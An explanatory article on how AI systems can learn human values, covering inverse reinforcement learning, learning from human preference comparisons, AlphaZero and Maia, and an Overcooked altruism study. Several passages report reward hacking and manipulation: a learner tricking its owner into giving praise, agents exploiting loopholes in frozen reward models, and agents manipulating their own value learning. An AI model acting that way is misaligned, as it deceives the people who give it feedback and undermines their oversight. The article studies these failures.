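# How an AI System's Design Determines Whether It Can Learn Human Values from Observation

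## What it means for a machine to learn values from people

Value learning is an approach in artificial intelligence (AI) research in which a system infers what people value from evidence, instead of following values that its programmers wrote down. The evidence can be almost anything people do or say, such as the route a driver takes home, a choice between two answers, or a sentence in a novel. Whether a particular system can learn this way depends on its design, which determines what data it receives, what it can infer from them, and whether those inferences affect its behavior.

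The proposal developed between 2011 and 2015, mostly among people thinking about machines far more capable than any that existed at the time. They worried that a programmer who tries to state human values in code will end up stating something else.

### Why learn values instead of writing them down

Daniel Dewey's version, from 2011, starts with a complaint about reinforcement learning, the method by which a system learns through trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a system aims at reward. People aim at other things, and so, Dewey argued, a very capable reinforcement learner would often work at cross-purposes to them. His replacement is an agent that does not know at the outset what it should maximize. It has a pool of candidate utility functions (a utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is) and an account of what counts as evidence for one candidate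 over another. It weights each candidate by its current probability and takes the action with the best weighted average. Leaving aside uncertainty about what an action will bring about:

expected value of an action = sum, over all candidates U, of P(U | evidence) × U(result of the action)

*Superintelligence 21*, an online reading-group guide, compares this agent to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. That person acts on a best guess while trying to find out more.

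The book the group was reading, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued against the alternative of programming values directly. Bostrom asked what a programmer would have to type to give a machine the goal of promoting happiness. Happiness, like justice or freedom, is not a basic term in any programming language. Defining it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or human nature, only postpones the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

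(This argument has aged unevenly. Neural networks trained on large amounts of text now contain usable representations of words like "happiness" that nobody defined by hand. But they got those representations by learning, which rather supports the preference for learning over writing.)

Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) examines what a written goal leaves out. If a very capable machine is told to cure cancer without harming the patient, the goal still permits stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping test subjects. His clearest example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion, which Hibbard later acknowledged to be flawed, to train a recognizer for happy faces, voices and gestures, then have a powerful system bring about as many recognized happy expressions as possible. The system would score best by manufacturing enormous numbers of cheap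 animatronic figures. The goal refers to the count of happy-looking things and has no term for their size or moral worth, so a strong optimizer sets both to whatever makes the count highest. Patching the goal doesn't help much, because a system forbidden to build animatronics would still maximize the count by the next easiest method.

Soares compares learning values to recognizing cats in videos. Nobody can write down a rule for recognizing a cat, yet people routinely train programs that do it. Perhaps people could also train programs to learn values that nobody can write down.

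This argument assumes that human values have many parts and that missing one can ruin the result, a premise Soares does not defend. Learning can also reproduce the original mistake. Soares points out that if the training data include happy people rated highly and suffering people rated poorly, but no animatronics, then the data fit the rule "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are good."

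### Policies, rewards and running the problem backwards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and an agent tries to make the total of these numbers large over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers supply the reward function and the system searches for a policy that scores well on it.

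The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as reinforcement learning flipped, where the system observes behaviour and has to work out the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their version assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, which people's behaviour rarely is.

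Inferring a person's reward function prepares a machine for new situations better than copying the person's actions does. A robot that has only copied the path from the stove to the table gets stuck when someone leaves a chair in the way, whereas one that has inferred the goal of getting the soup to the table without spilling it can plan another path.

A value learner differs from a reinforcement learner that gets its rewards from people. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates the difference with an owner who occasionally calls something the machine did "friendly". The reinforcement learner tries to maximize how often it hears the word, so tricking the owner into saying it works as well as earning it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else, and tricking the owner would make that evidence less reliable. One commenter on the guide doubted that the difference would survive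 in practice, because the machine receives only the labels, and "do whatever produces the label" fits them exactly. Another replied that it depends on the machine's model of where labels come from. If the model treats the word as a consequence of friendliness, producing the word by other means doesn't make the machine's actions any friendlier. That answer seems right, but the designers would have to make sure the machine has such a model, since the labels alone won't produce it.

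### The channels

A channel is any route by which evidence about people's values reaches a system. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveyed the channels that robotics and machine learning had used and found that most involve a person picking one option from a set. The pick is informative because of the options she passed over. The paper's running example is a robot crossing a room with a rug in it, where staying off the rug, keeping it clean, and reaching a goal on the far side might each matter.

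Demonstrations suit tasks that people do easily but describe badly, such as walking or driving. When someone shows the robot a path around the rug to the goal, she implicitly rejects every other path she could have taken, including those that cross the rug, graze its edge or never reach the goal. One demonstration therefore gives evidence about all three concerns. But nobody writes down the rejected paths, so the robot has to guess what the person could have done instead, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions.

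A comparison doesn't have this ambiguity, because the person sees two paths and picks one. It also gives less information. If both paths reach the goal and she picks the one that avoids the rug, her choice is evidence against the idea that she likes walking on the rug, but it doesn't show whether the goal matters to her. Comparisons have the advantage that people can judge performances they could never give themselves.

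Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rated a learner against what they had expected of it, so a "good" or "bad" doesn't always represent the same amount of reward. The same clumsy manoeuvre might earn praise on the first day and a reprimand on the thirtieth. To interpret a rating correctly, the system needs an estimate of what the rater expected.

Developers now rely heavily on human comparisons and ratings to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually fit a reward model (a reward function learned from human judgements) and then train the language model against it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that practitioners mostly use the method to improve particular skills, and seldom measure how well the result matches particular values. Developers can therefore collect feedback that could teach a model human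 values, but use it for another purpose.

Text can convey what behaviour can't show, such as rules, reasons, and opinions about situations that nobody present has been in. But it needs more interpretation than the other channels. The system has to connect words to conduct, then consider what else the speaker might have said. Read literally, "Do not go into the water" allows a robot to stand still forever. A listener who notices that the speaker could have said "stay where you are" will conclude that she wants the robot to go somewhere.

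Passive observation is watching people who are not trying to teach anything. Jeon and colleagues call the resulting evidence leaked, and the category is broad. Someone who hits a robot's off switch indicates that she would rather it stop than do what it was about to do. Even an empty room holds evidence. If a short cut to the door crosses a pristine carpet, people have presumably been walking around the carpet, and the robot should do the same. Leaked evidence is plentiful and takes people no effort to produce, but nobody has checked that it matches what a teacher would want to convey.

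No single kind of feedback is best at every stage of learning. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose which kind to request, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons were more informative later, when it was refining its estimate.

### From choices to values

What a person does is never the same thing as what she values, so every value learner needs a human model: an assumption that links the two. The crudest is that people always pick the best option, and it falls apart the first time somebody makes a mistake. A more forgiving model lets people err, but makes bad errors rarer than small ones:

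P(action) = exp(b × value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(b × value) over all the available actions

or, for short, P(action) is proportional to exp(b × value). Here exp is the exponential function, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 she chooses at random. As b grows, she takes the best option nearly every time. Psychologists and economists used this noisy-choice model long before AI researchers took it up. Jeon and colleagues add a justification: among all the ways a person could choose while falling short of the best by a given average amount, this one assumes the least about her otherwise.

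Suppose an observer wants to know how much a woman cares about helping her neighbour compared with doing her own work. Under hypothesis A, helping is worth 2 to her and her own work is worth 1. Under hypothesis B, the values are swapped. The observer sets b = 1 and initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The woman then spends an afternoon helping her neighbour.

If A is true, the chance that she would help was exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. If B is true, it was about 0.27. Because the observer started out thinking A and B equally likely, Bayes' rule (multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescale so that the results add up to 1) gives A a probability of about 0.73. Each afternoon of helping multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.72, and each afternoon of her own work divides them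 by the same factor. After three afternoons of helping, the odds are about 20 to 1 and the probability of A is about 0.95.

The arithmetic is easy. The assumptions under it carry most of the weight, and three of them can fail quietly.

The result depends on the assumed value of b. If the woman chooses much more haphazardly, with b = 0.2, three afternoons of helping justify a probability of only about 0.65, and an observer who assumed b = 1 is far too confident. The result also depends on the list of options. If a power cut had made her own work impossible that day, helping was all she could do. Helping was then certain under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence for either, but an observer who hasn't heard about the power cut still moves to 0.73. The calculation also treats the three afternoons as separate choices. If she made one promise on Monday and kept it until Wednesday, the observer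 has counted one decision three times.

Evidence from several channels combines in the same way, with a separate b for each. Suppose the woman also tells the observer that she would rather help. If people are more reliable in such statements than in how they spend an afternoon, we might set b = 2 for the statement. One afternoon of helping plus that statement then brings the observer to 0.95, just as three afternoons did.

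### Three things people mean by "learning values"

"Learning values from people" can mean learning to predict what people will choose, to represent what they value, or to pursue what they value. A machine can do one of these without the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The observer at 0.95 can do all three. It can predict that the woman will help again tomorrow, with a probability of about 0.71, and it has numbers that represent what helping and working are worth to her. If it is a robot with a free afternoon and a design like Dewey's, it can also act on those numbers. Helping the neighbour has an expected value of about 1.95 and doing the woman's own work about 1.05, so the robot helps the neighbour. A program that only tallied her afternoons could also make a decent prediction, but it would contain nothing about value.

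In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) argues that a system could predict people's choices very well without knowing what they value. Economists in effect use "preferences" to predict choices while leaving out the reasons for them. In an experiment he cites, young children point at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A model that perfectly predicted their pointing would have to attribute to them a preference for fewer treats, which is surely not what they want.

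Leaving out the reasons also makes it hard to extend values to new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner's property reached upwards indefinitely. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. Someone who knew why landowners cared about the space above their fields could see that the new rule did them little harm, which a record of their past preferences alone would not have shown. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using the fact that people hold many of their values because those values serve more basic ones. A learner could then infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour, and extend them to cases she has never met. How well this works depends on how much of what people value is structured this way, and Sotala's examples of inner conflict,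 such as an addict who wants a drug and wishes he didn't, suggest that some of it is not.

Pursuing human values is a step beyond understanding them. As Soares notes, a system can understand what its makers intended without being built to act on it.

### Five questions to put to any system

None of these works sets out the conditions for value learning in a single list. The order used below is meant only to make very different systems easier to compare. It follows the evidence from the person to the machine's behaviour and back to the person.

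1. Does evidence about values enter the system? A narrow system, built for one task that fixes its inputs and its objective, may have no channel at all; a chess program, to take the example that George Wang (2023), in *What is value learning?*, gives, may contain no code for taking in human behaviour.

2. Can the system represent the value? A reward function can only take account of features, meaning properties of a situation that it has some way to register. If nothing in the robot's description of the room corresponds to the rug, no number of demonstrations will teach it to keep off. Representations can also shift under a value the system has already learned. Soares imagines a machine trained to make diamond, with training data that count carbon atoms. Later it adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, finds nothing labelled "carbon atom" in its new picture of the world, and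 becomes nearly indifferent between outcomes.

3. Does it have a sound human model? The power cut and the promise show how a poor one goes wrong on good data. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a mistaken model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand, in which case learning has done harm.

4. Does what it learns govern its actions? In Soares's sketch of a value learner, new evidence changes the ratings that the system gives to possible outcomes, and those same ratings select its actions. That link is a piece of design. A general system, one that takes in many kinds of data and can act on many kinds of task, may hold a rich picture of what people value in one place and choose its actions by something else.

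5. Can it influence the evidence? Learning about the weather doesn't give a machine a reason to change the weather. Values are different, because the values a system already has bear on whether it gains from learning new ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that they can affect how willing an agent is to learn, and how likely it is to manipulate the process if it can. He shows that the problem has a full solution for agents that keep a probability distribution over utility functions, as Dewey's does, but adds that nobody yet knew how to build a general agent of that kind.

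## Game-playing programs without and with human judgements

AlphaZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2017, taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It received no evidence about what people value while it learned. Other programs used many of the same methods but also took in human moves or judgements, so comparing them with AlphaZero shows what each kind of evidence adds.

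### How AlphaZero learns

When AlphaZero plays chess, its neural network's only input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids representing the position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the grids contain. For the current position and each of the seven before it, twelve grids mark where each kind of piece stands for each side, and two record repetitions. The remaining seven grids hold the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves since either side made progress.

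The network has two outputs. The first, p, is a set of probabilities over 4,672 conceivable moves, from which the program removes the illegal ones. The second, v, is a single number from -1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

Training starts from random weights and repeats a loop:

1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has seldom tried. The result is a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it comes from looking ahead.
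2. The program picks a move according to π. It does this for both players until the game ends.
3. The rules of chess give the final position a score, z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, -1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

Step 4 works by reducing a quantity known as the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over all moves of (π × log p) + c × (sum of the squared weights)

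Suppose the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, but the network had predicted v = 0.2. The first term is then 0.8 squared, or 0.64. Suppose also that the position offers two moves, and that the search gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the network gave each 0.5. The second term is then about 0.69, and it would fall to about 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The third term penalizes large weights, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

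In chess this took nine hours and 44 million games. After about four hours AlphaZero was already stronger than Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, and in a match of 100 games it won 28 and drew the rest. (Some people later disputed the conditions of the match.)

Silver and colleagues also list all the knowledge of the games that they gave the program. It consists of the rules, a network shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length after which a chess game counts as a draw. The list does not include people's preferences.

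### Why more games would not help

This system is very good at learning, but it would not pick up human values even with a larger network and another billion games, for a reason unrelated to its ability.

Imagine an ideal reasoner who knows the rules of chess and AlphaZero's code, and who receives the records of all 44 million games. She wants to know whether most people would rather hear an unwelcome truth than a kind lie, and she starts out 60 per cent confident that they would. Each move in those records came from the code, the rules and a random number generator. None of these would have run differently if people had preferred kind lies. So the games have some tiny probability q if people prefer the truth, and exactly the same probability q if they don't. By Bayes' rule, her new confidence is

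0.6 × q ÷ (0.6 × q + 0.4 × q) = 0.6

The q cancels, so her odds don't change. For the observer who watched a woman help her neighbour, each afternoon of helping multiplied the odds by 2.72, but a game of self-play multiplies them by 1, so even 44 million games leave them unchanged. The same holds for any other hypothesis about what people value, as long as the games would have been just as likely if the hypothesis were false.

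This reasoner is far better placed than AlphaZero, which has no hypotheses about people. The argument therefore sets an upper limit on what any learner could extract from the games. More computing power wouldn't raise that limit, because it only helps a system use the information already in its data.

During self-play, AlphaZero discovered the twelve openings that people play most often, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. The simplest explanation for this is that these openings work well for anyone who wants to win at chess, not that AlphaZero learned something about people. Someone who already knew that people want to win could use AlphaZero's games to predict some of their moves, but couldn't learn from the games that people want to win.

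In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, chose the same move as a human player. The strongest version they tested matched the human move up to 46 per cent of the time, although it had never trained on a human game. But the agreement hardly varied with the players' skill. One version matched about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, a range from modest to strong amateurs. This is what one would expect if the agreement came from the positions and not from any knowledge of the players.

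### The objection that people made the rules

People invented chess, though, and people at DeepMind decided that their program should win at it. Surely some human values got in that way.

In a sense they did. A visitor who had never met a human being could study the rules of chess and conclude that its inventors liked contests between equal armies. But the visitor would learn this from the rules, and once she knew the rules, the games would add nothing. In symbols, with V for a hypothesis about human values:

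P(V | rules and games) = P(V | rules)

Neither the first game nor the last changes her beliefs about V. How much human thought went into the rules makes no difference, because all of it went in before training began.

The objective is also a poor guide to what its designers wanted. AlphaZero's objective rewards winning, but Silver and colleagues wanted to show that one general method could master several games given only the rules, which is why they used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go. Someone who inferred their values from the objective would wrongly conclude that they cared most about winning games.

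AlphaZero also doesn't treat its score as evidence of what somebody wanted. The score z enters a formula that changes the program's weights, and no part of the program could revise the score given better evidence. The designers wrote the goal down, which is the practice value learning is supposed to replace. That is fine for chess, because the rules define winning exactly.

The objection is stronger in other settings. A designer's choices can leak information about the task into the environment, where a learner can pick it up. People who later trained programs on Atari games discovered this.

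### Programs that learn from human games

AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo did study human play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go, so a program had to get its knowledge either from databases of games or from playing itself. AlphaGo used both methods. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network correctly predicted 57.0 per cent of expert moves in games it had not seen, compared with the previous best of 44.4 per cent from other groups.

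Silver and colleagues then had the network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, to move it "towards the correct goal of winning games". The retrained network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the one that only imitated people. But the imitating network was more useful in the finished program, where it suggested moves for the search to explore. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a wider variety of promising moves, whereas training to win optimises for a single best move.

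Human behaviour had a lasting influence on which moves AlphaGo considered, but the rules alone determined what counted as success. If the players on the server had valued beautiful patterns over winning, AlphaGo would have learned to consider some pretty moves and then rejected those that lost. Its successors used no human games and were stronger, which suggests that AlphaGo had gained mostly knowledge of Go from people.

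The chess program Maia has the opposite design. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the same kind of network as AlphaZero but trained it only to predict what a person would play next. They made nine versions, one for each band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million games from the website Lichess. They also removed the search, because looking ahead made the predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. People at this level don't look ahead the way a computer does. Unlike Leela, each version was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, and these peak accuracies ranged from 50.8 to 52.9 per cent of moves. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders.

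Prediction has improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1 per cent accuracy for the latest version, Maia-3, on a set of positions where the original Maia gets 51.6 per cent. Accuracy near 100 per cent shouldn't be expected because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position.

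Monroe and colleagues also put their new network design into Leela, which raised the engine's rating by more than 100 points. The same architecture can therefore produce a program that beats people or one that imitates them, depending on the games it trains on and the answer that training treats as correct.

Human moves contain a lot of information about the people who play them. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on predicting the play of strong players and of individuals, describes earlier systems that can recognize a player from her games, and one that adapts to a new player after about 20 games. Yet a player's moves are very weak evidence of what she values away from the board. Two players with the same rating, one of whom gives half her income to charity, will mostly play the same chess. Suppose that charitable players offered a certain sacrifice 21 per cent of the time and everybody else 20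 per cent. Seeing the sacrifice would then multiply the odds that a player is charitable by 1.05. To draw even that inference, somebody would already have to know about the difference from evidence other than chess.

Maia's makers assumed even the desire to win. For a separate network that predicts blunders, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish. That definition is sensible for most games on Lichess, but it would also count a mother's move as a blunder if she made it to let her small son take her queen. Maia itself doesn't need to assume that players want to win, because its training treats whatever move the person made as the right answer, even if it was a mistake. *Playing Dumb* (2026) notes this about Maia's successor, Maia-2. Maia learns to predict people's moves without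 any representation of what they were trying to achieve.

### Asking people which clip is better

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the written goal with human judgements. They trained programs on seven Atari video games and eight tasks for simulated robots, such as running or balancing a pole. The programs never received the score. They learned what to aim for from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one.

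Three processes ran at the same time:

- The policy, here a neural network, played the game or moved the robot. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
- The system cut clips of one or two seconds from this behaviour and sent them to a person in pairs. She could choose either clip, call it a tie, or answer that she couldn't tell, in which case the system threw the pair away.
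- A second network, the reward model, learned to give each moment of play a number that would explain the person's choices. These numbers were the predicted reward that the policy then tried to increase.

As the policy improved, it produced new kinds of behaviour for people to compare, and the new comparisons corrected the reward model.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. Then

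P(the person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the noisy-choice model from earlier, with two options and b = 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Just as the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other, the gap between two clips' rewards gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

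A person might compare two clips from the table-tennis game Pong, one (A) in which the paddle returns the ball and one (B) in which it misses. If the current reward model gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 0.5, the formula predicts that the person will choose A with a probability of about 0.82. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is about 0.20 if they choose A and about 1.70 if they choose B.

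To reduce the penalty, training raises the total of the clip she chose and lowers the other, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip she rejected. That probability is 0.18 if she chooses A, so the totals change little, and 0.82 if she chooses B. If she chooses B and each total moves by half of 0.82, A's total drops to 1.59, B's rises to 0.91, and the predicted probability that she chooses A falls from 0.82 to 0.66. In practice, training changes the totals by adjusting the network's weights, which also shifts the rewards of similar-looking moments. A few thousand comparisons can therefore shape the reward for millions of frames.

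The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals, so the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, and the team rescaled them to a standard range. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.82 to 0.79 and caps the probability of any choice at 95 per cent. The entire human model is that people compare the total reward in two clips, with some noise, and occasionally press the wrong key.

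The comparisons had to be the only source of information about the task, so the objection about designers applied here too. Many of these environments end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, and Christiano and colleagues found that such endings reveal the task even when the program can't read the score. They removed these endings and blacked out the score on the screen, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

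The robots learned from 700 human comparisons per task and the Atari programs from 5,500. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, the Ant, human comparisons worked better than those simulated by a program that always prefers the clip with the higher reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The Atari results were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched ordinary training or came close. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the programs improved a lot but didn't catch up. Human comparisons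 usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Enduro, they worked better than ordinary training with the same algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. A program trained on the score seldom overtook one by chance, so it had little to learn from.

With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because clips of a second or two are hard to judge in that game. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The people comparing clips had not seen this behaviour early in training, so they had not rated it worse than scoring.

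The most interesting demonstrations had no score to compare with. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach a program to drive level with the other cars in Enduro. In the standard version of that task, people had preferred clips in which the program overtook. The game was the same and the learning method hardly differed, but the program drove differently because people had judged it differently. If they had wanted something else, the program would have received different evidence and done something else. AlphaZero's data do not depend on what people want in this way.

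### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons convey information slowly. A choice between two clips carries at most about one bit, and in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. They also noted that at the start of training, a program moving at random in a difficult game makes no progress, so every clip shows it failing and the rater has no good behavior to choose.

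To address this, they had an expert game tester record between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the program began by imitating the expert's play. It then trained with the same loop of clips, comparisons and reward model, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In some runs the system also generated extra comparisons automatically, by pairing a clip of the expert with an early clip of the program and marking the expert's as better.

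In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone produced no progress, but demonstrations made it possible. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Comparisons added something too. With only about 1,000 of them, the programs beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Pong is the clearest case. The expert was bad at it and lost by an average of eight points, while the trained program won by 19. A program that could only copy would have inherited the losing, but the reward model had captured what the expert was trying to do, or at least what the raters thought good play looked like. (Most of these runs, including the one behind the figure of 19, used simulated raters, who knew the true score and never made a mistake.)

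The human raters caused more trouble. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips in which the character died as worse, although the game's score doesn't penalize dying, and the program became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting rewards sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball on purpose, since a restart offered an easy hit. Raters also made clear mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their answers, which did real damage in Montezuma's Revenge but little elsewhere.

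Ibarz and colleagues count these as misalignments between the reward model and the game's score. Whether they are also failures of value learning depends on what the raters wanted. If the raters cared about the character's survival, the reward model got that right and the score is the wrong standard. But it's hard to believe they wanted a program that drops the ball to get an easy return. They were trying to encourage good habits one clip at a time, and the human model treated every choice as evidence of what they valued for its own sake.

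Comparisons also show which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as comparing rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if it happens to receive other pairs that include a reward in between.

The researchers then tested whether a finished reward model could train new programs by itself. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train programs from scratch, with no further human comparisons. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new programs found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the actual score fell sharply. When raters kept comparing clips during training, they could mark a loophole as bad soon after the program started to use it, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation of this kind. The reward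 model was therefore accurate for behaviour that people had already seen, but unreliable for new behaviour that a program might find while optimizing against it.

### A reward for one task

Each game or robot had its own reward model, which learned the reward for that task only. For Atari, the model took four small, consecutive images of the screen as input and produced a number. A model that had learned to favour overtaking in Enduro could not detect courtesy, pain, or anything else that doesn't appear in those images. In the robot experiments, the human judges were also limited to what they could see. The standard rewards for those tasks penalize large forces in the joints, but a person can't see force in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty.

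The contractors who rated the clips also contributed few values of their own. The researchers asked them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and told them which things were better. In Space Invaders, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. For the swimming robot, the goal was to move the middle of its body to the right as fast as possible. The contractors were mostly passing on a goal the researchers had already chosen, and used their own judgement when a clip was ambiguous. This was reasonable because the experiment needed a known right answer to measure against. But the results show people conveying a goal through comparisons, which is much easier than a machine discovering what people care about.

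The Atari scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later developers kept the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula and the separate reward model, and applied them to the written answers of language models. Today's chess engines also use AlphaZero's combination of a network and a search, as does a Minecraft assistant that must work out what its user is trying to build.

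## Learning altruism by watching people play a cooking game

The people who compared Atari clips were mostly passing on a goal the researchers gave them. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to learning what people care about. They recorded people playing a video game in which helping another player required a sacrifice, and let the players decide whether to help. They then used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer how much each of two groups cared about helping. They propose more broadly that an AI system could learn the values of the community it works in, much as a child does, instead of following one universal code.

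### Two unequal kitchens

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, in which players cook meals against the clock. The screen shows two kitchens side by side, with one cook in each. To make a soup, a cook puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it and delivers it for 10 points. The onions are close to the stove in the left kitchen and much further away in the right one. The left cook can leave an onion for the right cook on a square between the kitchens, called the "cooperation bridge". Doing so takes time she could have spent on her own soup, and a round lasts only 60 seconds.

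Each participant played three rounds, first in the kitchen on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. The other cook was always a program, though the participants didn't know this. When the program had the kitchen on the right, it called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed.

All 300 participants lived in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The team expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist. In the first round, the Latino participants did share more, averaging 0.24 onions per delivered soup compared with 0.14 for the White participants.

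That gap is small compared with the variation within each group. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, larger than the averages. In an earlier version of the paper, Oliveira, Li and colleagues' *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variance in sharing, so a player's group predicts little about whether she will share. Men shared more than women, and they made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White ones. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical correction for gender. But the team sorted the recordings for training by group alone, so the programs probably learned some of the effect of gender along with whatever they learned about culture.

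In the second round, the program helped a random half of the participants by leaving onions on the bridge. These people then shared about twice as much in the third round as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. Because one minute of help changed how generous people were, it is harder to treat sharing in this game as a settled value. The team used only first-round play for training, so the help did not affect the training data.

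### From recorded play to a reward function

The procedure had six steps.

1. The team cut the recordings into short traces. Each trace starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when she puts it in her own pot or on the bridge. This produced 2,958 traces, of which 476, or 16 per cent, ended at the bridge.
2. They made one set of traces from the Latino participants and one from the White participants. For comparison, they also made a set in which every onion went to the bridge and a set in which none did.
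3. They described each moment of play with 18 numbers. Fourteen of these give the cook's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, the direction she faces, and her place on the shortest path from the onions to the stove. The other four record whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the cook is holding an onion, and whether the other cook is.
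4. A small neural network, with random weights at first, turned the 18 numbers into a single number, the reward.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on this reward.
6. The program compared the situations this policy reached with the situations people had reached, corrected the reward, and went back to step 5.

The correction in step 6 follows a simple rule:

change in a situation's reward ∝ (how often people reach it) − (how often the policy reaches it)

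Suppose people take 16 of every 100 onions to the bridge and the current policy takes 5. The difference is +11, so training raises the reward for having an onion on the bridge. The policy puts the other 95 onions in its own pot, compared with 84 for people, so training lowers the reward for filling its own pot. The next policy shares a little more. Once the policy visits each situation as often as people do, the differences are zero and the reward stops changing. As with the Atari reward model, each correction also changes the reward for similar situations.

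The team then examined how much individual features contributed to the reward. Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for onions in the pot, as expected in a game about making soup. The Latino function gave more reward than the White one for an onion on the bridge and for the other cook holding an onion. On a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other cook holding an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino function and 0.08 in the White one.

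The 0.27 figure for Latino players may partly reflect the circumstances in which they chose to share, rather than how much they valued the other cook having an onion. Each trace ends when the onion lands on the bridge, before the other cook can pick it up, so any onion the other cook holds during a trace must have come from its own store or from an earlier gift.

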